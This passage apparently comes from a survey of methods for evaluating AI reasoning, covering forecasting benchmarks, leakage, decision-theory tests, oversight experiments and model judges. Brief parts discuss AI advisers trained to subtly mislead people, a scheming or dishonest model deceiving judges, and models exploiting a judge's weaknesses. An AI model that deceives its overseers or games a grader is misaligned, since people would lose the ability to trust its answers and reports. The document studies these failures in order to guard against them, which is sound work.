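The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions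 that researchers write from news reports can also give away their answers. One was whether somebody would find a body inside a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a given day doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is that recent. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

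Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose an event happened, and a model with no leaked information would have given it a probability of 0.6, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the model forecasts 0.8 and scores 0.04, which is three quarters less error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes w(2 − w) of the error, so even w = 0.3 removes 51%.

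The usual check for a leak is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Better scores on the earlier events suggest a leak. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern of scores as a leak.

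They also prove that no amount of past-casting data can separate the two without outside information. For example, if a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without leaks could be anywhere between 0.15 and 1. Researchers can look for a sudden change at the cutoff, because general knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop there. They can also compare the model with one that can't have seen the answers and whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found signs of a leak at the cutoff in one case, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose earlier scores had looked suspiciously good. Past-casting can therefore still be useful, but claims based on it need one of these checks.

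### How models compare with human forecasters

ForecastBench avoids most of these leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions are dataset questions, which follow templates and cover figures such as share prices or counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction sites and are more often about one-off events.

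In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November 2026.

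The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024. The first group of superforecasters and the latest models have no questions in common, so the institute has to estimate each question's difficulty and adjust the scores. It says this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems are being compared with human performance at a fixed point in the past. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

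A system may also score well on the market questions without reasoning well itself. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, and Dominus (2026) checked in *The Copier Line* whether any of them had improved on it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that copied the price would therefore have looked excellent. Partly for this reason, Paleka and colleagues had recommended measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast.

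*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in Metaculus's own comparisons, a team of professional forecasters scored better than a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the leads could have been due to chance. In May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual bot on Metaculus's leaderboard.

Bots have since done much better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to the public. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, which ended in September. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, still describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head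 contests.

A single tournament can also reward luck, because many of its questions may depend on the same event. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and 100 questions will all resolve "yes" if it wins and "no" if it loses. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who assumes the party will win gets either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but takes first place half the time. Running several tournaments over different periods would show that the gambler's forecasts are worse.

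The best systems are probably now close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear outcomes. Whether they are ahead is unsettled.

### Medium-range forecasts as a laboratory

A good forecasting record is useful in itself and could also help with questions that nobody can check in time. Lukas Finnveden proposes a way to use it for this in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), based on how much feedback is available at different distances.

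Models could write, answer and resolve huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's news. A model trained on so much data could learn heuristics that nobody can put into words. Questions about the next 1 to 12 months would supply less data, but enough to compare ways of reasoning. Researchers could instruct different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and see which ways lead to better forecasts. For questions more than a year ahead, there would be no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning. They would use the results from the 1 to 12 month questions to decide what to look for.

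Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons. "Arguments from analogy tend to do badly" is the right sort of lesson, because a person can consider why it holds and whether the reason still applies 20 years ahead. They couldn't do that with a 100,000-word prompt that improves forecasts for no apparent reason.

The laboratory would also have to test for deception. In one version of the experiment, the AI advisers would try to help people forecast well. In another, a red team (people who look for weaknesses by acting as attackers) would make the advisers as subtly misleading as possible. If people who took the misleading advice made terrible forecasts without noticing, researchers should assume that a scheming AI system could also mislead people about long-range questions.

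Learning even simple lessons would take a lot of data. Suppose one style of reasoning improves the Brier score by 0.01 on average, and the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 independent questions, the standard error is 0.15 / √100 = 0.015, larger than the effect. With 2,500 it is 0.003, small enough to detect the difference. Questions from the same few months are not independent, so more of them would be needed.

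A lesson could also hold over six months but not over 20 years. Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting a little. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that AI progress may be an exception, because people who reasoned from a broad idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, may have done better than those who relied on past frequencies. If so, a laboratory that mostly used ordinary news questions would teach its models the wrong habit for forecasting AI progress, one of the subjects Finnveden most wants help with.

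To address the problem of distance, Finnveden proposes training a capable model only on data from before a certain date, perhaps 3, 30 or even 300 years ago. Researchers could then test the model's long-range reasoning against what happened later. They would have to date the training data reliably. For the longest ranges, they would also need synthetic text written by other models, because too little old text may survive. Those models would have been trained on more recent data, so the text they write could reveal later events.

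### Definite questions inside a contested subject

Another kind of proxy comes from the contested subject itself. Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, and its best-known dispute concerns Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers someone a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

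Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the option that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. In causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of the choice matter. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both. Philosophers have argued about this since the late 1960s without settling it.

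DTBench has 407 questions with definite answers about Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's choice is evidence about how its copies or its predictor behave. Many are about what a particular decision theory recommends, which someone can work out without knowing which theory is right. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked every answer. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, missing about eight questions.

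Another 130 questions are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. They have no objectively correct answers, and Cooper and colleagues leave them out of the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

Claude Fable 5's score of 98% shows that it can apply these theories to the situations in the test almost without error. This rules out one source of bad answers, since a model that misunderstood what CDT recommends could hardly have a worthwhile opinion of it. But two philosophers who got every question right could still defend opposite theories. They would disagree about whether an agent should care about what its choice is evidence of or only about what it causes, which the 407 answers don't address.

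Models that do better on the definite questions also tend to agree with EDT more often on the attitude questions. This may not be because understanding the problems leads to EDT. The stronger models may have learned from more text by people who dislike CDT, and training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes Kimi K2.6 after training in situations like a prisoner's dilemma against one's own twin. On the attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The training may have caused this shift without any argument having persuaded the model.

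### Answers that only the experimenter knows

Forecasts and decision theory problems test the model's own answers. Researchers also want to know whether a person can judge the work of a model that knows more than they do. To test this, they can choose questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge. The judge is a non-expert or a weaker model and works with the stronger model's help. Debate researchers use this design, as does much of the research on scalable oversight, which tries to strengthen human supervisors by giving them AI assistance.

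A persuasive model that is usually right will raise judges' scores whether or not they can tell good arguments from bad, so counting correct answers with and without help is not enough. Finnveden suggests comparing how well a model persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of anything. Suppose judges accept the right answer 80% of the time when the model argues for it, and a wrong answer 75% of the time when the model argues for that one instead. These judges would do well with an honest model, but a dishonest one could usually mislead them.

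In OpenAI's version, called weak-to-strong generalization, the weaker judge is a model, and a stronger model is trained on its labels. The experimenter then checks the stronger model against the true answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the same strong model trained on true answers 80%, the method has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75% of the difference between the weak model and the strong model trained on true answers. The strong model can therefore do better than the weak model that labeled its training data, at least when it doesn't copy some of the weak model's mistakes.

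The subject of the questions may affect the result. Finnveden contrasts asking whether a program contains a backdoor with asking what would follow from an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. The second question is vaguer and more political, and the aids that help people judge code may not help with it.

Questions whose answers are hidden from the judge also differ from questions with no known answer. If the experimenter has the answer, someone has already settled the question, and the stronger model may have read the result in training. The judge then has to draw out information the model has. If the question is whether a moral theory is sound, the model may have no such information, and the judge has to assess reasoning that might be mistaken on both sides. These experiments are good at exposing methods that fail even when an answer exists, but they are weaker evidence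 that a successful method would work when there isn't one.

### Does the skill carry over?

Skill at questions with checkable answers probably carries over in part to questions without them, since models rank in much the same order on LMCA as on general benchmarks, most of which have answer keys. But newer models also have other advantages that could explain the similar rankings, including more training data about philosophy.

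Skill at questions with checkable answers doesn't perfectly match skill at conceptual reasoning. Cooper and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many outside benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The best models have nearly mastered the DTBench questions that have definite answers, but they remain noticeably worse than experts at judging arguments in LMCA. That comparison is limited because most of LMCA covers other subjects and the two tests have different formats.

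Forecasting offers a more direct test, because researchers can change one feature of the question at a time. A conditional forecast asks, for example, how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. That is more useful for choosing a strategy than a forecast of who will win. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Current systems may have improved, and the institute is preparing a new test. Still, a drop after such a small change is a reason not to assume that forecasting skill carries over to ethics, which differs much more from ordinary forecasting.

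A correct conditional forecast doesn't necessarily identify a cause. For example, a bad economy might both help the Democrats win and persist after the election, so a correct forecast could link their victory with a bad economy even if they did nothing to cause it. To get causal questions with checkable answers, researchers at the institute use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Whether results from the game hold for real governments is another, milder transfer question.

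Evidence about longer horizons comes mostly from human forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of their short-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated progress in AI. The experts had put the risk of human extinction this century well above the superforecasters' estimate, and the short-term results gave no reason to prefer either group's view. Even if the more accurate forecasters had tended to agree about extinction risk, that would have been only modest evidence, because the people who are best at forecasting next year's events can share a mistake about the next 80 years. *Improving Judgments of Existential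 Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback and the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes as the basic difficulty.

Models trained only on old text could eventually provide direct evidence about long-range forecasting, because we already know what happened after the text was written. Ethical questions have no recorded outcomes that settle them. The closest available test would be to choose a reasoning method because it improves forecasts, then check whether it also brings a model's ratings of philosophical arguments closer to experts' ratings. A positive result would support the approach only if the experts are right, but a negative result would be strong evidence against using forecasting to develop reasoning methods for philosophy.

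## Grading open answers with rubrics and model judges

Software can mark forecasts and multiple-choice questions about decision theory. But people who ask a model about ethics or strategy usually want an argument or a plan, and someone has to read it to grade it. An expert needs several minutes to grade even a short critique, so an evaluator with thousands of answers often uses a model judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. The evaluator writes the criteria, decides whether the judge will see answers one at a time or in pairs, supplies some rated examples, runs the judge several times, and compares a sample of its grades with human grades.

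### Writing the criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric has a single overall grade. An analytic rubric has a grade for each of several dimensions, as LMCA's does. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Chen, Han and colleagues recommend criteria that are explicit, organised, independent of each other, and specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same result.

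*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free software that grades answers with rubrics and model judges. For yes-or-no criteria, the software adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divides by the total of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Criteria with negative weights lower the score when met.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the essay meet it? |
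|---|---|---|
| Gives a relevant reason for its conclusion | 3 | Yes |
| Answers a serious objection | 2 | No |
| Separates whether fish feel pain from whether their pain matters | 1 | Yes |
| Cites evidence that does not exist | −2 | Yes |

The score is (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Without the invented evidence, it would be 0.67.

The essay can't get credit for a point that isn't in the rubric. Suppose it includes the point that some farmed fish eat large numbers of wild fish, so a farm may kill many more animals than it raises. That could be the most important point in the essay, but it adds nothing to the score unless whoever wrote the rubric thought of it first. The problem is worse for conceptual questions than for chemistry exams, since answers to conceptual questions are often good because they contain something the reader hadn't considered. Broader criteria would give credit for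 such points, but when Zhu and Lazar broadened the criteria in *MoReBench*, a very small model scored almost as well as a leading one.

Splitting a grade into small questions doesn't always make the questions easy. In the table, the judge still has to decide which objections are serious. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports that three AI systems had written on research questions. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of verdicts about listing items or going into depth.

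Overall, the two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.53, which implies that chance would have produced about 54% agreement. Both judges ranked Gemini's research system above OpenAI's, but the difference was statistically significant only when Claude was the judge.

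By default, *Autorubric* sends each criterion to the judge separately, so that a favorable judgment on one doesn't influence the rest. The judge can reply that it lacks the information to decide. This is better than a forced guess, but the evaluator then has to choose whether to count an unanswered criterion as a failure or leave it out of the score.

Evaluators often discover what a rubric lacks only after people have used it. LMCA's raters could often tell that a vague critique was bad, but Cooper and colleagues found that none of the seven scores recorded this reliably, although the clarity score came closest.

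### One answer at a time or two

With pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a grade. With pairwise scoring, it sees two and picks the better one. The evaluator can then turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a positive strength γ such that

Probability that answer i beats answer j = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

If two answers have strengths of 3 and 1, the first should win 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices.

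Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested this method on 1,271 short arguments about 20 topics. Crowd workers had already made 13,952 comparisons of the arguments on logic, persuasiveness, and how well they would help resolve a disagreement. Of 12 open-weight models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama matched the crowd workers' choices best, with a kappa of 0.493. Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

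Those figures are hard to interpret because only one crowd worker judged each pair. The model did as well as a person if a second worker would have agreed with the first at a kappa of about 0.5, but much worse if the two would have reached 0.8.

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, compare models with human experts on a harder task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals, then asked ten researchers to score them. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt confident about both judged one clearly better. Based on other researchers' scores, they estimate that an expert would agree with these choices about 77% of the time. The models scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, was distinguishable from chance, and only barely, because the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 percentage points.

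Pairwise scoring didn't help Claude Fable 5 much. It reached 58% when it scored each proposal separately and Baig and colleagues compared the scores. Evaluators shouldn't assume that comparing is easier than grading for a model, even though it may be for people.

### Showing the judge rated examples

Marked examples can show a judge how strict to be. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on university chemistry answers, which teachers had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Five marked examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts. It corrected 54 of its mistakes but made 32 new ones. Rao and Callison-Burch balanced the examples between passes and failures, because a judge that sees mostly passes may learn to pass everything.

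Examples helped less reliably with research proposals. In *TASTE*, they helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. In their written justifications, the models often applied simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher had liked before. Baig and colleagues therefore left the examples out of the final test and gave models only the rubric.

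Cooper and colleagues use more closely matched examples to grade newly written critiques in LMCA. They give the judge the rubric and expert ratings of other critiques of the same position.

With the Aunt Dahlia argument, for example, the judge would see that experts gave almost no marks to a critique that found an "ought" in the premise about what she believes, and almost full marks to one that found it in the premise that all her beliefs are true. If the new critique repeats the first mistake in different words, the judge only has to recognise a claim the experts rejected, rather than discover the mistake by itself, which Claude Opus 4 failed to do. The ratings also show what these experts mean by a 0.3 or a 0.7 better than a general rubric can.

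The old ratings help less when the new critique makes a point that none of the rated critiques made. The judge then has to assess the point largely on its own, and it might mark the critique down for not resembling the highly rated ones. The method also works only for positions that already have rated critiques.

Cooper and colleagues don't give a figure for how accurate the resulting ratings are. An evaluator could measure their accuracy by hiding one expert rating at a time and having the judge predict it from the others. Experts would still have to rate some of the new critiques, because a stronger model may write critiques with flaws that none of the old ones have.

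### Running the judge again, or for longer

A judge can give different grades to the same answer, so evaluators often run it several times and take the average or the majority verdict. This helps only if the judge's mistakes vary between runs. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict from three runs would be right about 78% of the time if its mistakes were independent, but still only 70% if it made the same mistakes on every run.

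In Ocampo and colleagues' tests, at most 7.75% of a model judge's choices changed across three runs, but even the best model agreed only moderately with people. The smaller models were more stable than the larger ones but less accurate, so stable grades are little evidence that a judge is right.

A panel of different models has the same limit if they share a weakness, such as overrating fluent writing.

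More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Claude Fable 5's score on *TASTE* rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, but no other model improved with more effort in both the pairwise and the single-proposal format. In the 2025 LMCA results, a "thinking" mode reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, but both differences were within the margin of error.

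### What judges get wrong

The order in which a judge reads two answers can influence its judgment. In *TASTE*, a model's stated probability that one proposal was better changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two were swapped. If a judge gives a proposal 70% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the evaluator can average these to 57.5%. Averaging removes a consistent preference for the first answer, but models that changed their answers more also tended to score worse, even though Baig and colleagues averaged both orders. A large change is therefore a reason to doubt the judge even after averaging.

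A judge may also ignore part of the rubric. The rubric in *TASTE* included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' justifications still suggested that fit with the question drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. So if a judge gives too much weight to something irrelevant, removing it from the prompt may work better than telling the judge to ignore it.

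*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) cites surveys that found that model judges commonly prefer longer answers, and other work in which models won comparisons through style without reasoning well. Rao and Callison-Burch instead tested whether a judge notices excessive length when asked about it. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, so evaluators who add "penalise padding" to a rubric can't assume that the judge will notice padding.

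The same judge was also lenient, on average scoring answers about 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked them well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Leniency matters when a score has to pass a threshold, but much less when the evaluator only needs to pick the better of two answers.

A more serious error for conceptual questions is approving an answer that sounds like good reasoning but contains none. A judge's written explanation offers little protection against this. For example, Claude Opus 4 gave the weak Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 and wrote a long justification of the score. Rao and Callison-Burch require the judge to explain every verdict, but warn that it may produce the explanation after reaching the verdict and that human review is still necessary.

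Kim and Yang try to avoid judges' biases by scoring the structure of a chain of thought. A small classifier labels each sentence as a claim, evidence, a link between the two, a hedge or another type. The score is higher when the labels and their order fit approved patterns, such as evidence followed by a claim. Across 39 sets of questions and seven models, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74.

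Those questions had answer keys, however. The score also doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true or supports the claim, and a hedged claim gets only half the credit of an unhedged one. On a question such as whether fish feel pain, the hedge may be the most accurate part of the answer, so this measure could favour confident, empty reasoning even more than a judge would.

Researchers also worry that judges prefer writing in their own style. *TASTE* can't test this because one model wrote all the proposals. The clearest numbers on machine-written arguments come from an experiment that trained a judge on LMCA ratings, but they concern model-written text in general.

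### A judge trained on expert ratings

LMCA normally has a model reason at length several times and averages its ratings. This takes a lot of compute and makes the judge difficult to train. Developers could train the judge on examples of good reasoning about each critique, but experts would have to write them, and most of LMCA's ratings come without comments.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, instead of recording the digit it chose. For example, if the model gives 8 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.2, its rating is 4.0 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 6.7. The same critique and prompt always produce the same rating, so the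 run doesn't need to be repeated.

Qwen's ratings were almost as accurate without reasoning as with it. In a small trial before training, its weighted pairwise ranking error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the errors were 0.065 and 0.050. The researchers couldn't read Claude's digit probabilities, so they approximated its quick rating by averaging eight short answers.

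They then trained Qwen on the experts' overall ratings. The obvious target would be the average rating, but a model can get the average right for bad reasons. If the expert's rating falls halfway between two digits far apart on the scale, the model could give each of those digits a probability of one half and never consider the critique mediocre. The researchers instead trained it towards a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the expert's rating r. The target for digit k and the loss are

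qₖ ∝ exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

Loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the model's probability for the digit and σ sets the width of the curve. With a rating of 3 and a σ of 1, chosen here for illustration, the target is about 0.40 for the digit 3, 0.24 each for 2 and 4, 0.05 each for 1 and 5, and almost nothing for the rest. A model that favours 4 loses a little, and one that favours 9 loses a lot. That suits ratings from experts who might themselves have said 4 on another day.

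The researchers used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways and went through each training set three times. Ranking error on the test critiques fell in all five splits. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

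Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. On one split, the expert rated 100 of the test critiques 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The gap between the two rows may come from the fluency of the model-written critiques or from how Cooper and colleagues selected them. But on average, the untrained judge overrated worthless critiques by people almost as much as those by models, so a preference for machine writing can explain only a small part of its leniency.

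Three epochs of training were too few. On one split, the researchers trained a new version for twelve epochs, using 262 critiques instead of 343 so they could set some aside to monitor progress.

| Test on that split | Untrained | Three epochs | Twelve epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Longer training cut the English error by about half overall. That large a gain from a few hundred ratings supports the researchers' view that the model already had much of the ability and needed little training to show it. But the twelve-epoch result comes from a single split. Emery Cooper also rated nearly all of LMCA's critiques, so some of the gain may reflect her habits as a rater. Testing the judge against experts who had no part in LMCA would show how much of the gain is specific to her ratings.

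### What rewording and translation rule out

Rewording the critiques hardly changed the trained judge's ratings, and the judge kept its advantage over the untrained model. That advantage should have shrunk if the judge had mostly memorised which phrases go with low ratings.

Translation into Mandarin changes the text much more. In Mandarin, the judge trained for three epochs did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The researchers tried the judge trained for twelve epochs on one split, where it did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. The longer-trained judge therefore probably doesn't depend on English wording, and the earlier failures may have come from stopping training too soon.

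Neither test removes cues such as the length of a critique, the number and order of its points, or how confident it sounds, so a judge that rewards length could pass both.

An evaluator could test this by keeping the style and changing the argument. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques begin with the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they blame. The evaluator could write a pair of equal length that differ only in the premise blamed, and see whether the rating falls from near 1 to near 0. A judge that relies on length or tone would rate both about the same.

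The untrained judge had also passed the rewording test, since paraphrasing barely changed its ratings, but it gave many worthless critiques 0.9 or more. A judge can therefore be insensitive to wording and still have very poor judgement.

### What an evaluator should report

A judge's agreement with experts means little without the experts' agreement with one another, measured in the same way on the same answers. If a judge's correlation with experts is 0.6, that is poor when two experts correlate at 0.9 with each other, but close to the best possible when they correlate at 0.6. Epoch AI publishes LMCA scores with the estimated ceiling of 85, and Baig and colleagues show every model's accuracy beside the experts' 77%. Such comparisons are harder across studies. Favero, Gaudeau and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, reviewed 46 studies of models that grade argumentative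 essays and found that their datasets were not comparable, partly because raters were arranged differently.

The evaluator should also say which human judgements went into the comparison. In *TASTE*, researchers' first preferences agreed with other researchers' only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after a discussion, and between 42% and 59% for every other combination of confidence and stage. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a large gap in score, which raised agreement further. Selecting clear cases makes the labels more trustworthy, but a judge that does well on them may still fail on the close calls that a user may want help with.

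An evaluation report should also include failed runs. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, for example, the token limit cut off most of one model's ratings but almost none of another's, and a reader who didn't know this could mistake the truncated ratings for bad judgement.

A model judge may not be able to replace experts even if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. Different experts make different mistakes, while a model judge can make the same mistake every time, and anyone who finds it can exploit it. Ordinary test answers may rarely trigger that mistake because nobody wrote them to. The researchers had not tested the trained Qwen judge on critiques written to mislead it, and they expect models trained against such a judge to find many of its weaknesses.

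To test for this, an evaluator could take 50 critiques that experts consider worthless and have a model rewrite each one to raise the judge's score without repairing the argument. Experts would check that the rewrites are still worthless, and the evaluator would report how many the judge now rates above a typical good critique. Some of the rewrites should be long and intricate, since people can also miss a flaw in a complicated argument. Cooper and colleagues included clarity in their rubric partly for this reason.

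## Prompts and reasoning habits that have been tried

Once evaluators can grade open answers, they can test ways of improving them. The easiest is to change the prompt. Some instructions, such as asking for a chain of thought, come from work on language models. Others come from research on human judgement or from the habits of careful debaters. The table lists ten instructions that a model can follow in a single attempt.

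| Habit | Instruction to the model | Why it might help | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think longer | Reason step by step before answering | Each written step adds computation | Language models |
| Split the question | Answer the parts, then combine them | Narrower questions are easier | Both |
| Start from base rates | Begin with how often similar things happen, then adjust | Vivid details distract from the usual outcome | Human forecasting |
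| Argue the opposite | List reasons for and against | It counters a one-sided search for support | Human judgement |
| State the strongest objection | Write the best case against your answer | A weak objection is too easy to dismiss | Debate and philosophy |
| Imagine failure | Suppose the answer proved wrong and explain why | Explaining a failure is easier than foreseeing one | Human judgement |
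| List cruxes | Name the claims that would change your answer if false | Effort goes to the points that matter | Debate and philosophy |
| Give a probability | Say how likely each claim is | Others can check it for calibration and coherence | Human forecasting |
| Study rated examples | Read some answers with experts' ratings first | Examples show the expected standard | Language models |
| Review the draft | Look for mistakes and correct them | Spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it | Both |

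Psychologists have tested some of the borrowed habits on people. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues had people with firm views on capital punishment assess studies about it. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias. They were less biased when asked to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

A habit that helps people may not help a model. Arguing the opposite helps people partly because they are attached to their own views. A model that gives in too easily to users has nearly the reverse problem, so telling it to look for objections could make it abandon a good answer.

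### Prompts tested on forecasts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested many of these habits in one study. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each changed the control prompt in one way. The table shows how some of these prompts affected the Brier score, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

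| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine failure (a "premortem") | −0.008 |
| Reflect on your own thinking | −0.005 |
| Criticise your own answer | −0.004 |
| Study examples | +0.007 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
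| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two differed reliably from the control, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found reliable gains from the two prompts about past frequencies and from one with an instruction to step back from the question. But the simpler analysis treated every forecast as independent, although four models answered the same questions, so the main analysis deserves more weight.

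A small benefit could still exist. The standard errors were about 0.005, so the study would often have missed a true improvement of 0.01. Many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature a week later, also gave a model little to reason about.

The Bayesian prompt may have made forecasts less accurate by making the models too confident. Its forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average of 17.2 points, without making them less accurate.

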